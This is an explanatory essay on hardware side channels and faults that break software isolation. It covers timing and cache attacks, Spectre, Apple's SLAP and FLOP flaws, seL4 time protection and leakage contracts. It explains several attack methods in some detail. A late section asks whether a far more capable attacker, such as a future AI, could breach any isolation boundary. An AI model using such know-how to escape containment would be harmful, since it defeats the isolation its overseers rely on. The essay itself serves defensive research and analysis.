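# Side channels and hardware faults that break software isolation, and whether they can be closed

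## What isolation promises and how hardware breaks it

Isolation means keeping programs that share a machine from reading or changing each other's data. People trust the operating system and the chip to isolate a banking app from a game on the same phone, or one company's software from another's on the same processor in a cloud server. Side channels and hardware faults can bypass this protection even when the software's logic has no errors. A side channel is an unintended effect of a computation, such as its running time or power use, from which an observer can learn a secret. An attacker who deliberately causes a hardware fault can change data they have no permission to write.

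### Five boundaries and the machine underneath

An isolation boundary is a line that software or hardware is supposed to keep data from crossing. The most familiar boundary separates processes, which are running programs that each have a private view of memory. The operating system maintains page tables that translate the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory, and it leaves other programs' private memory out of that program's tables. A second boundary protects the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs at a higher privilege level. Programs can enter the kernel only through system calls and exceptions. A third boundary separates virtual machines, each of which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, adds another layer of page tables to keep each one within its own share of physical memory.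 *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) describes how these three boundaries work on x86, the family of processors that Intel and AMD make.

A browser sandbox limits a web page's scripts to that page and little else. A secure chip, such as the one in a bank card, stores a key and signs or decrypts with it without revealing it. The boundary is the chip's package, and the attacker may be the person holding the card.

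All five depend on the difference between architecture and microarchitecture. The architecture is the documented behaviour of a processor: which instructions exist, what results they give, and which memory a program may touch. The microarchitecture is the internal parts that produce this behaviour, such as caches and predictors, whose state is not documented as visible. Two processors with the same architecture can run a program to the same result, but one can be much faster because their internals differ. Page tables and privilege levels control what a program can read architecturally, but not how long a read takes. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) point out in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* that kernels, protected processes, sandboxes and virtual machines all rely on a model of the underlying machine that is often idealised.

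### Lampson's confinement problem

Concern about such gaps dates back to at least 1973, when Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could give data to someone else's program and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program were forbidden to write files or send messages, it could encode a few bits in the bill it issues. It could also open and close a file in a pattern while an accomplice tests whether the file is locked. Or it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program would detect the changes in the machine's speed. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson observed that coding techniques from information theory can get a message through as long as the program has any effect on performance.

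Lampson gave the name "covert channel" to paths that were not intended for communication at all. The term now applies only when a sender and a receiver deliberately use such a path to communicate against the rules. In a side channel, the sender is a victim who leaks information unintentionally. The same physical effect can serve as either, and many of these effects involve time. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens. Covert channels and side channels need different defences. A programmer can rewrite an honest program so that its timing does not depend on its secrets, but Lampson's hostile program would be written to reveal secrets through its timing, so the system has to provide the defence.

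### Kocher's timing attack

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how much a non-malicious program can reveal through its running time. It attacked modular exponentiation, R = y^x mod n, the central operation of RSA decryption and Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The attacker knows the message y and the modulus n, and the exponent x is the secret key.

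Software computes this by going through x one bit at a time, starting with s = 1. At each bit, it multiplies s by y only if the bit is 1, then squares s in either case. For x = 5, which is 101 in binary, the program multiplies at the first and last bits but not at the middle one. Each multiplication takes time, so the running time depends on the secret bits.

One total running time reveals at best a rough idea of how many bits are 1. Kocher's method reveals more because a modular multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and the attacker knows the numbers. An attacker who has worked out the first b bits can repeat the victim's first b steps for every recorded message to get the same intermediate value s. They can calculate how long the next multiplication, s times y, would take for each message. If the next secret bit is 1, the victim did that multiplication,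 so messages for which it is slow will tend to have longer total times, whereas if the bit is 0, the calculated time is unrelated to the total.

The attacker tests each guess by comparing variances. Write the total time as T = e + t₀ + t₁ + … + t₍w₋₁₎, where w is the number of bits, tᵢ is the time spent on bit i, and e covers measurement error and overhead. The attacker subtracts the predicted times for the bits guessed so far. If all b guesses are right, the variance that remains across messages is Var(e) + (w − b)Var(t). Each correctly imitated step removes one Var(t), while each step after a wrong guess adds one, because the attacker is then subtracting a time unrelated to the victim's computation. The attacker keeps the guess that leaves the smaller variance and reuses the same recordings for the next bit. After a wrong guess, no later guess reduces the variance, so the attacker can detect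 the mistake and go back to correct it.

Kocher tried this on a 120-MHz Pentium. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and a full exponentiation took about 420,000 microseconds. With 250 timings, the variance test should in theory have picked the right option 84% of the time, and he reports 88.5%. (His description implies 2,540 trials, but he divides by 2,450. The larger number would give 85%, still close to the prediction.) His timings were accurate, and noisier ones would require more samples, roughly in proportion to the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings suffice when the spread is 10 milliseconds, adding a random delay with a spread of one second raises that to about 10 million.

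Always doing the multiplication and throwing away unwanted results does not solve the problem, because the squarings and later steps still vary with the data. Kocher preferred blinding, in which the program multiplies y by a secret random number beforehand and corrects the result afterwards, so that the attacker can no longer imitate the victim's steps.

### Caches, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Kocher measured a computation from outside, but a cache lets an attacker on the same machine watch parts of it. Main memory is slow, so processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small banks of fast memory. Tromer and colleagues put a read from the innermost cache at around 0.3 nanoseconds and a read from main memory at 50 to 150 nanoseconds.

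A cache stores data in lines, usually of 64 bytes, and each line of memory can go only into one group of places, called a set. *Microarchitectural Side-Channel Attacks* (Yarom, 2016) gives the example of a first-level cache with 64 sets of 8 lines each, or 32 kilobytes in all. Six bits of the address pick the set, so addresses 4,096 bytes apart map to the same set, and loading a ninth such line pushes out one of the eight already there. Each core typically has one or two small caches of its own and shares a larger last-level cache with the other cores. Page tables stop a program from reading another's cached data, but the program can still time its own reads to work out which lines are present.

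Flush+Reload needs memory that the attacker and the victim share. This is common enough, because operating systems save space by keeping one read-only copy of a library for every program that uses it, and some hypervisors merge identical pages from different virtual machines. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker flushes a chosen shared line out of every cache, with an instruction that x86 makes available to ordinary programs.
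2. The attacker waits while the victim runs.
3. The attacker reads the line again and times the read. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime; a slow one means that it probably did not.

Reading from main memory takes much longer than reading from cache. On an Intel Core i5, Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, measured 44 cycles for a read from the first-level cache, including measurement overhead, and 270 to 290 cycles for more than 98% of reads from main memory. A line that the victim has used will usually be in the last-level cache, which takes 22 to 39 cycles longer to read than the first-level cache, so they set the threshold for distinguishing cached reads from memory reads at 120 cycles.

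Their 2014 demonstration exploited Kocher's secret-dependent multiplication, this time in the encryption program GnuPG. The attacker watched one line each in the code for squaring, multiplying and reducing modulo n, checking all three every 2,500 cycles. A square and reduction followed by a multiplication and reduction meant a key bit of 1, while a square and reduction with no multiplication after it meant a 0. From a single signature, the attacker recovered an average of 98.7% of the key bits between two processes and 96.7% between two virtual machines. The attacking program and GnuPG had to run on the same physical processor, and the laboratory machines were otherwise idle.

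Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. The attacker fills (primes) a cache set with their own lines, lets the victim run, and then times how long it takes to read those lines again (probes). If the victim used any memory that maps to that set, it has pushed out one of the attacker's lines, and the probe takes longer. The attack is less precise than one that uses shared memory, because the attacker learns which set the victim touched but not which line.

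Tromer and colleagues used this to break disk encryption on Linux. They attacked a fast version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, that looks up values in tables. In its first round, the position of each lookup is a plaintext byte XORed with a key byte, so an attacker who knows the plaintext and sees which part of the table the cipher used learns something about the key. A 64-byte cache line holds 16 table entries, which leaves four bits of each key byte unknown, or 64 bits over the whole 16-byte key. Equations from the second round supply the rest. When the attacker knew the memory layout, recovering the full key took 800 writes to the disk, 65 milliseconds of measurement and 3 seconds of analysis. Attackers do better timing their own simple reads than timing the whole, more complicated encryption, which took around 500,000 samples even against an easier target.

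These first experiments used caches close to the core. In 2015, Liu, Yarom and colleagues extended Prime+Probe to the last-level cache, where it works between virtual machines on different cores (*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*).

### Sorting attacks by effect and access

Timing and cache attacks read data. Others change it, and the mechanisms behind the best-known attacks of both sorts need a short definition.

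A processor speculates when it executes instructions before establishing that the program needs them. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but lines it loaded meanwhile can stay in the cache. Yarom and Falkner saw code for the next squaring appear in the cache before the processor had evaluated the secret bit, and they moved their probes to avoid the disturbance. Four years later, Spectre and Meltdown used such traces to read memory.

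Dynamic memory, a computer's main memory, holds each bit as an electric charge that drains away, so the system must refresh every row of cells many times a second. Rowhammer flips bits by opening neighbouring rows so often that a cell loses its value before the next refresh.

Transistors draw current when they switch, so a chip's power consumption varies with the data it handles. Attackers use power analysis to recover cryptographic keys from those variations.

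Attacks also differ in the access they need, which determines who can attempt them. Some require control of the host. These matter little on a traditional system, where the administrator can read everything anyway, but confidential computing is designed to protect a program from the machine's operator, so the administrator counts as a potential attacker. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of side channels in memory, cites two such attacks on SGX, Intel's system of protected memory regions called enclaves. CopyCat follows an enclave's execution instruction by instruction, and Plundervolt uses software to lower the processor's voltage until the enclave computes wrongly.

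| Access the attacker needs | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remote connection | Timing a server's replies | Reads |
| Code on the same machine | Flush+Reload, Prime+Probe, Spectre, Meltdown | Reads |
| Code on the same machine | Rowhammer | Changes |
| Control of the host | CopyCat | Reads |
| Control of the host | Plundervolt | Changes |
| Device in hand | Power analysis | Reads |
| Device in hand | Faults from voltage, clock, light or electromagnetic pulses | Changes |

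### Four questions to keep apart

"Can hardware leaks be closed?" bundles together several questions that could have different answers.

A chip may have a finite number of leaks and still have more than anyone manages to list. Lampson thought the channels in the operating system of his day were surprisingly numerous, "but certainly not infinite", and he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Oleksenko and colleagues ran random programs on six Intel and AMD processors for 88 machine-days and looked for leaks that a model of the known ones did not predict. They found four new leaks, one of which exposed cached memory from one virtual machine to another, and rediscovered every known type that their set-up could reveal. This is good evidence that automatic search works, but random testing gives no estimate of how many leaks are left.

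Lampson argued that the channels can be closed in principle. A program that calls no other program cannot leak, though he considered that rule quite impractical. In his workable version, the customer dictates everything the program feeds into each channel, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk accesses. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead. The argument assumes that someone has listed all the channels, so the doubt about whether such a list is complete applies here too.

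Whether the leaks are closed in the machines people use depends on engineering and money. Oleksenko and colleagues describe repairs spread across hardware, firmware, operating systems and hypervisors, several of which turned out to be incomplete or useless. Some leaks have no patch because their impact looked small and the repair looked expensive.

Published results are an unreliable guide to whether an attacker can use what remains. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on microarchitectural side channels from 2014 to 2024, excluding those solely about speculative execution, and found an average of 5.72 evaluation flaws per paper. Some papers, for instance, never tested resistance to noise or reported only experiments run in tightly controlled conditions. Figures from a quiet laboratory machine do not apply to a busy cloud server,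 and a new processor generation can stop an attack from working.

The cloud is still vulnerable, however. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, note that Amazon's security documentation had ruled out Prime+Probe on the last-level cache as impractical. Flush+Reload was already unavailable, since cloud providers do not merge memory between customers. With existing methods, preparing to monitor all 57,344 cache sets of a typical Google Cloud Run server would have taken at least 14.6 hours, longer than most workloads stay on one machine. Zhao and colleagues cut this to 2.4 minutes, and an attacker who knows the target's position within its memory page needs only 896 of the sets. Their complete attack on another customer's signing program took about 19 seconds and recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a secret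 one-time number. They chose signing code with a known weakness, and the 19 seconds exclude the time needed to get the attacker's program onto the victim's machine. Still, better algorithms were enough to overcome the noise and short-lived workloads that had reassured cloud providers.

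## The view that faster hardware will always leak

Amazon misjudged an attack that researchers already knew about. The inexhaustibility claim is about leaks that nobody has found yet: it is the view that faster hardware will always supply new usable ones, however many old ones people repair. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Processors get faster partly by taking shortcuts that depend on the data they handle or on what ran earlier.
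2. A shortcut saves time, so a program that shares the processor can measure whether it happened.
3. Some shortcuts depend on data from the far side of an isolation boundary.
4. Each generation of processors adds shortcuts, and designers don't make the old ones safe as quickly.
5. Therefore a usable leak will always exist.

*Osiris* (2021), which presents a tool for discovering side channels automatically, makes the milder observation that hidden optimisations often leak. Showing that they always leak requires a general argument, and a group of browser engineers at Google supplied most of one.

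### Why Chrome stopped trusting its own language checks

In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues drew on their work on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In their model, each state that software can see corresponds to many hidden states of the microarchitecture, some of which make the next instruction run faster than others. A timing channel needs a trigger, which sets the hidden state according to a secret bit, and later code whose speed depends on that state.

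Taking away accurate clocks, the obvious defence, slows the attack without stopping it. On a 3 GHz processor, a read might take 3 cycles from the innermost cache and 12 from the next one, a difference of 3 nanoseconds. The clocks that programming languages provide typically tick every 1,000 nanoseconds. But an attacker can run the trigger and the timed code in a loop, and after about 330 rounds the differences add up to more than one tick. For a clock that keeps pace with the processor on average and never strays by more than B steps, the paper's "amplification lemma" gives the number of rounds as B/δ, rounded up, where δ is the difference per round. Attackers can also build their own clock, for example by having one thread count continuously in memory that another thread reads.

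McIlroy and colleagues argue that if a processor allowed each shortcut only a few times, so that nobody could amplify it, the processor would save only a fixed amount of time, which is negligible in a long program. The processor also could not hide the savings by making the program wait afterwards, because the program would then run no faster. They suspect that running in constant time may be the only way to avoid timing leaks.

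This is a strong argument, but the paper sometimes overstates it. It argues informally that "nearly all" optimisations are observable in this way, but later calls this a proof about any optimisation. Also, the program in the lemma sets the hidden state on purpose, which makes it a covert channel. To steal a secret, an attacker must get the victim to set that state in a way that depends on the secret.

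Speculative execution gave malicious scripts a way to read forbidden memory. JavaScript engines check that a position lies inside an array before reading the value there. A malicious script can pass valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then pass an invalid one. The processor reads the forbidden memory before the check finishes and uses the value it finds as a position in a second array. It then discards this work, but the line it loaded from the second array stays in the cache and reveals the value. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) points out that designers had assumed this discarded work had no security implications.

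McIlroy and colleagues used such tricks to build what they call a universal read gadget, a routine that can read any memory in its own process. Their attacks leaked over 1 kilobyte per second from C++ with an accurate clock, and over 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse one. A browser that ran two websites in one process could therefore no longer rely on JavaScript's rules to keep their data apart.

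Software repairs slowed programs down or were incomplete. Blocking speculation at every branch made a standard JavaScript benchmark take 2.8 times as long. Forcing mistaken reads to a harmless address caused a slowdown of only 10% to 19%, but it covered only some variants, and an engineer working on V8's compiler accidentally added an optimisation that removed some of the protections. The worst variant lets a read run ahead of an earlier write to the same address, so the processor briefly uses the old value. The paper reports no workable software defence against it. Chrome switched to site isolation, which puts different websites in different processes and relies on the hardware to separate them. The paper's conclusion is therefore about language checks on the processors of the time, and it treats safer hardware as an open design problem.

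### Seven shortcuts waiting in the literature

Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues (2021) argue in *Opening Pandora's Box* that other hardware optimisations could leak data as speculation does. They reason that chipmakers will turn to more exotic optimisations because they can no longer count on Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, for more speed. The most likely candidates are those that computer architects have already published. The team reviewed that literature and identified seven classes of optimisation that would expose data previously thought safe.

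| Optimisation | What the processor does | What an observer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Computation simplification | Skips or shortens easy operations, such as multiplying by zero | Whether an input is one of the easy values |
| Pipeline compression | Handles small numbers in fewer bits, or packs two operations together | Whether the numbers are small |
| Silent stores | Skips a write that would leave memory unchanged | Whether the new value equals the old one |
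| Computation reuse | Looks up an earlier result instead of calculating it again | Whether the inputs match earlier inputs |
| Value prediction | Guesses a result and carries on before the real one arrives | Whether the result matches the guess |
| Register-file compression | Saves space when registers hold common or repeated values | Whether a register holds such a value |
| Data memory-dependent prefetching | Uses the contents of memory to guess which addresses to fetch next | Contents of memory, including data the program never uses |

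All seven undermine constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. If an attacker can learn whether two values are equal and controls one of them, they can keep guessing until it matches the other. Guessing a 32-bit secret all at once could take 2³² tries, or about 4 billion. If the hardware compares one byte at a time, 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries are enough.

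Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested such an attack on a simulated processor with silent stores, which skips a write when the same value is already in memory. The victim was a server running constant-time AES that leaves intermediate values in memory after encrypting. The attacker has the server encrypt chosen messages, which write new values to the same places. If a write is skipped, the attacker has guessed the old value correctly. Eight values of 16 bits each are enough to work out the key, so the attack needs at most 8 × 65,536 = 524,288 attempts. One skipped write changed the total running time by more than 100 cycles, but the researchers had added instructions to the victim's code by hand to amplify the difference. A real attacker would have to find suitable instructions already there or get the same effect from another thread.

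The prefetcher example is more worrying because it reads arbitrary memory without speculative execution. Suppose a program goes through a list Z, uses each entry as a position in a second list Y, and uses what it finds there as a position in a third list X. A prefetcher that recognises this pattern reads a few entries ahead in Z and follows the chain early. Because it has no information about where Z ends, an attacker can put a number just past the end, and the prefetcher will use it as a position in Y. The attacker can choose the number so that this position falls on any secret in the address space. The prefetcher then uses the secret as a position in X, and the cache reveals which line of X it fetched. No chip with this prefetcher was available for testing, but tests confirmed that Linux's checker for small programs inside the kernel accepts code with the right pattern.

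### Checking the forecast on Apple's chips

Apple's processors have since confirmed part of this. The M1, released in 2020, turned out to contain a data-dependent prefetcher, which the GoFetch attack later used against cryptographic code. Apple added a value predictor in the M3 in 2023. It also built a load address predictor, which is closely related to value prediction but isn't one of the seven classes.

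Kim, Genkin and Yarom (2025), in *SLAP*, found the address predictor in the M2 and A15 and their successors. It tracks the addresses that one load instruction reads. If they go up in equal steps, the processor guesses the next address, reads from it if the data is in the cache, and continues with the result for up to 600 cycles before it corrects a mistake. An attacker trains the predictor with about 500 evenly spaced reads. When the attacker then makes the program read somewhere else, the processor still briefly reads the next address in the series.

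The steps can be no longer than 255 bytes, but an ordinary program can still reach a distant secret by placing the secret's address at the predicted location and following it during speculation. This leaked 9,140 bits per second on an M2, with no errors in the median run. Web pages can't handle addresses directly, so in Apple's Safari browser the attackers filled memory with text strings until the target page's text landed within 255 bytes of their own. Safari's clock ticks only once a millisecond, so they amplified the signal, as McIlroy and colleagues had predicted. They recovered the sender and subject of a Gmail message. On a test page the rate was 0.384 bits per second, or about 21 seconds per character, with 87.9% of bits correct.

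The value predictor guesses the data itself. *FLOP* (Kim, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) found that the predictor activates when a load instruction keeps returning the same value, and that 250 repetitions train it reliably. For loads of 8 bytes, the size of a memory address, it predicts only zero. *FLOP* suggests this may be a safety measure, but it didn't protect Safari, which labels each object's type with a 4-byte number. The attacker trains the processor to expect one type of object and then supplies another. The processor predicts the old label, so the type check passes and the processor treats the attacker's numbers as an address to read. This leaked 0.492 bits per second with about 90% accuracy, and the team recovered location history from Google Maps and an event from Apple's calendar service.

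Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had expected value prediction to reveal only whether a value matched a guess. They identified the right optimisation but underestimated what attackers could do with it. The rest of their forecast is harder to judge because it has no deadline. Chip makers also don't publish their designs, so a class of optimisation with no known example may be absent from real chips or may not have been found yet.

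### From a leak to a usable attack

A processor can leak something without letting an attacker get a particular secret across a particular boundary. Some shortcuts depend only on public information. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discuss a form of computation reuse that looks up earlier results by the names of the registers involved, without comparing the values in them. It reveals which instruction ran, which constant-time code already treats as public. Comparing values gives the best performance, but using names still gives a substantial speed-up. Not all fast hardware depends on the data. For example, an adder that always takes one cycle reveals nothing about its inputs.

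Small design differences can also determine how much memory a leak exposes. The prefetcher that follows three lists can expose all the memory in its address space, while a version that follows two exposes only a little data just past the attacker's own. Software can sometimes close a leak too. *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures* (2024) describes a way to rewrite cryptographic programs to withstand silent stores and computation simplification.

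The Safari attacks also depended on Apple's choice to have Safari put the attacker's page and a page it opened into the same process. In browsers built on other engines, FLOP could reach only pages on other subdomains of the attacker's own site, according to Open Web Advocacy's *SLAP and FLOP*. The group campaigns for Apple to allow those engines on iPhones, so it has a stake in the comparison. When the flaws became public in January 2025, AppleInsider reported in *Two Apple Silicon chip flaws could make your private data vulnerable* that there was no evidence criminals had used them.

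"Always" may also be too strong, because a finished chip has a fixed set of circuits and therefore a finite list of shortcuts, which defenders could in principle work through completely. They couldn't do this by testing every state, since a 32-kilobyte cache alone holds 262,144 bits and so has 2^262,144 possible contents. They would need to prove something about all states at once. Leakage contracts, which are formal statements of everything a processor may reveal, are designed for such proofs.

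A product line has no such limit, because each new chip can add features that leak. The M1 had neither of Apple's two new predictors, the M2 had one and the M3 had both. But Apple chose to add them, and it left them out of the slower, energy-saving cores on the same chips. New leaks will keep appearing indefinitely only if designers keep adding such features without making them safe.

### Attackers far more capable than any human

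A stronger version of the claim is that no isolation boundary could hold against an attacker far more capable than any human, such as a future AI system. An argument for this could start from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' remark that processor complexity "has outpaced attacker bandwidth", meaning that leaks stay hidden because too few people are looking. The flaw in Apple's address predictor is consistent with this. Phones with the A15 went on sale in 2021, and the SLAP team reported the flaw to Apple in May 2024. An attacker who could examine chips much faster would probably find more leaks.

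Such an attacker wins every time only if two further premises are true. The first is that attackers find leaks faster than defenders close them. But defenders can use better search too, and chipmakers have the design files, whose secrecy McIlroy and colleagues call a major obstacle for outsiders. A chipmaker with equally capable tools would have the advantage before a chip went on sale. The attacker's position improves after that, because nobody can change the circuits and software can only switch off or avoid what the designers made optional. For example, an Arm setting meant to keep timing independent of data disables the M3's value predictor but not its address predictor, though the developer Hector Martin later found a different setting that helps against SLAP.

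The other premise is that the leaks are strong enough to use. A skilled attacker can do a lot with a weak leak, as the amplification in Safari shows, but noise limits how much information any attacker can get from a channel. An attacker also can't recover a secret that never affects anything they can measure. SLAP's speculative reads worked only on memory mapped into the attacker's own process, so reaching a secret elsewhere would take a second leak that crosses the process boundary. Meltdown was such a leak on earlier chips, but that doesn't prove that every future chip must have one.

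## The view that isolation can be guaranteed by design

If new leaks appear only because designers keep adding unsafe shortcuts, designers could stop adding them. According to this view, people can design hardware and software so that specified leaks are provably absent. They would define what an observer can see and then prove that no secret affects it, instead of finding and repairing leaks one at a time.

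### Noninterference

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. A system has it if the observer sees exactly the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret, so the observer can't learn anything about the secret.

The program that Kocher attacked fails this test. It does two multiplications when the exponent is 5 but three when it is 7 (111 in binary), so an observer with a precise enough clock can tell the runs apart. If the program always took the same total time, it would satisfy noninterference for an observer who sees only the total. Someone who also watches the cache might notice a difference, so a proof of noninterference always applies to a particular kind of observer.

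Such a proof holds however intelligent the observer is, because no analysis can tell two identical records apart. Secrets would be protected even from attackers far more capable than any human, provided that those attackers see no more than the observer in the proof.

Proofs of this kind already exist for working software. The developers of seL4, a very small operating system kernel (a microkernel), have proved that its code matches its specification, using a program that checks every logical step. They have also proved noninterference for storage channels, in which one program changes stored data and another reads the result. The seL4 Foundation has announced that the isolation proof now extends to the kernel's code on AArch64, Arm's 64-bit architecture, under a list of assumptions. The existing proofs do not cover timing.

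### Partition, flush and pad

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) proposed that operating systems separate programs' effects on timing as strictly as they separate memory. The system sorts programs into security domains and partitions the hardware between those domains where it can. It flushes the rest whenever it switches domains, and pads each switch to a fixed length of time.

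It partitions the larger caches by page colouring. A page's physical address determines which cache sets its lines can occupy, so the operating system can sort pages into groups, or colours, that never compete for the same sets, and give each domain different colours. A cache of size S with w lines per set has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size. The second-level cache on the tested Intel chip holds 256 kilobytes with 8 lines per set, so with 4-kilobyte pages it has 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. The 32-kilobyte first-level cache has 32/(8 × 4) = 1, so colouring can't divide it.

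First-level caches and branch predictors therefore need flushing. The flush can leak information, because the processor first has to write modified cache lines back to memory. A program that modifies many lines delays the start of the next domain, and a program in that domain can measure the delay. On an Arm chip, this channel carried about 1.4 bits per symbol sent. Padding closes the channel by making the system always wait long enough for the slowest possible flush before it starts the next domain.

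The kernel must be partitioned too. When only programs' own memory was partitioned, one program could still send another 395 bits per second by choosing which system calls to make, because each call brings different kernel code into the cache. Ge and colleagues therefore gave every domain its own copy of the kernel. They also blocked interrupts that belong to other domains, since a program could otherwise set a timer to interrupt another domain.

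They built all this into an experimental version of seL4 and measured the leaks as mutual information, the average number of bits that an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from each symbol. On the Arm chip, time protection reduced all six channels between programs taking turns on a core to levels that sampling noise could explain. On the Intel chip, the second-level cache still leaked 0.05 bits per symbol, down from 2.7. They attributed the remaining leak to the prefetcher, because disabling it reduced the leak to 0.006 bits.

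The protection had little effect on overall speed. A switch between domains took about 30 microseconds instead of at most 1 or 2, but the system switched only every 10 milliseconds. When benchmark programs shared a core with an attacker and had half the cache, the overall effect ranged from a 5.5% slowdown to a 2% speed-up. Some programs ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. Passing messages between programs slowed the most, taking up to 15% longer on the Arm chip.

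These results depend on domains taking turns. Two domains running on different cores still share the path to memory, and one can signal to the other by using up that path's capacity. To confine a program that leaks on purpose, the system must therefore run only one domain at a time. For the cloud, Ge and colleagues aim only to stop side channels. They consider covert channels impossible to prevent there, because virtual machines can communicate with the outside world.

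### What the hardware has to supply

The prefetcher was one example of a wider problem. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the x86 and Arm chips his group studied had no instruction for flushing many of the structures inside a core. On x86, the only instruction that flushed the first-level caches also flushed every other cache level. To avoid this, Ge and colleagues read and jumped through blocks of memory as large as the first-level caches, but they warn that this may not clear the caches completely.

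Researchers have since added the missing instruction, called fence.t, to CVA6, an open-source processor core based on the RISC-V architecture. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) report that fence.t resets everything inside the core that isn't part of the documented architecture, then waits until a set time. The instruction needs 0.4% more silicon, takes no longer than flushing the first-level data cache, and closed every known timing channel on that processor. Sison adds that Cheshire, a platform based on CVA6, now also has a last-level cache with partitions of adjustable size, which software can flush separately.

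Resetting hardware state between domains is the best answer so far to the inexhaustibility claim, because designers don't need to know how an attacker might exploit a new predictor as long as the reset clears all its stored state. But it doesn't protect secrets from other code in the same domain. The attacks on Safari worked because the attacker's page and the target page shared a process, so time protection would help only if the browser put them in separate domains.

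### The unfinished seL4 proof

Measurements can miss a channel, so the seL4 team wants a proof. Comparing two runs exactly would require the full sequence of memory accesses, but manufacturers don't specify how their processors reorder accesses or choose which cache lines to replace. Buckley and colleagues instead list every address the kernel might touch while it serves a domain. If all of these "touched addresses" lie inside the domain's own partition, their order doesn't matter, and the proof can cover every possible sequence of reads, writes and flushes.

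They proved that a kernel that meets this condition, on a single core with suitable hardware, prevents microarchitectural timing leaks between domains. They have not finished proving that seL4 meets it. The existing proofs are well over a million lines long, and many assume that some kernel operations change nothing, but recording a touched address counts as a change. Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the original plan had broken more than 685 proofs, in addition to those the team had already repaired. Nair describes a modified approach in *Updating L4v invariants to aid time protection proofs*.

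The team also has to show that the result holds for the code that runs, which is difficult because a program can match its specification and still leak. For example, if a specification allows a function to return any integer, a version that returns a secret key satisfies it. In *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*, Liang works on showing that the kernel's C code stays within the right partition if an earlier version written in Haskell does. Even then, the planned proof would initially cover only domains that never communicate. Sison has presented one-way messages designed not to leak anything back to the sender, but the team still has to verify them.

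### Leakage contracts

Time protection can't stop a program from leaking its own secrets. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0. No reasonable processor could hide that difference. Programmers, in turn, can't avoid a processor's leaks if they don't know how it works. A leakage contract divides the responsibility between processor and programmer by stating what the processor may reveal.

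In the definition by Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, the contract gives each program p and starting state σ a trace C(p, σ). The state is the initial contents of memory and registers, including any secrets. The trace lists what the processor may reveal, such as which instructions run and which addresses they read. H(p, σ) is what an attacker observes on the hardware, such as the contents of the cache over time. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states:

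C(p, σ) = C(p, σ′) implies H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′)

A processor satisfies the contract if any two secrets that give equal contract traces also give equal hardware observations. The programmer must make sure that secrets don't change the contract trace. If both conditions hold, noninterference follows, and the programmer doesn't need to know how the processor works inside.

The bounds check that Spectre exploits shows why the choice of contract matters. Suppose an array A has 16 entries and a program reads A[y] only if y is less than 16. It then reads entry A[y] × 64 of a second array B. An attacker supplies y = 20, which points past the end of A to a secret that is either 0 or 1.

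| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace under a contract that ignores speculation | Check fails, program skips both reads | Check fails, program skips both reads |
| Trace under a contract that includes speculation | Reads A[20] and B[0] on the wrong path, then skips both | Reads A[20] and B[64] on the wrong path, then skips both |
| Cache of a processor that speculates | Contains B[0] | Contains B[64] |

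Under the contract that ignores speculation, the traces are equal but the caches differ, so the processor violates the contract. Under the contract that includes speculation, the traces differ, so the processor is allowed to reveal the secret. The programmer then has to prevent the leak, for example with an instruction that stops speculation after the check.

Contracts range from one that permits no leaks, which only an ideal processor with no side channels satisfies, to one that permits every leak, which any processor satisfies. Proving that a processor satisfies its contract is therefore of little use unless the contract is strict enough for software to rely on. Guarnieri and colleagues also used contracts to compare hardware defences against Spectre. On their model processor, the defences stopped sandboxed code from reading past its bounds, but cryptographic code that had already loaded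 a secret still needed its own protection.

### Verified cores and tested chips

Reineke reviews the processors that researchers have checked against contracts or similar properties. They are open-source RISC-V designs or simple research models, and the full proofs cover only small ones, such as Ibex, a 32-bit core for embedded devices.

| Processor | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, Sodor-2, Ibex | Proof that the core satisfies a contract | Relatively simple cores |
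| A simple out-of-order core | Proof that the core satisfies a contract | Far simpler than commercial designs |
| Ibex | Proof that also covers power use | Needs manual work by experts |
| BOOM, a complex out-of-order core | Proof that certain instructions are safe with secret inputs | Excludes all branches and memory accesses |
| CVA6, which can run Linux | Contract inferred from test runs | May miss leaks |

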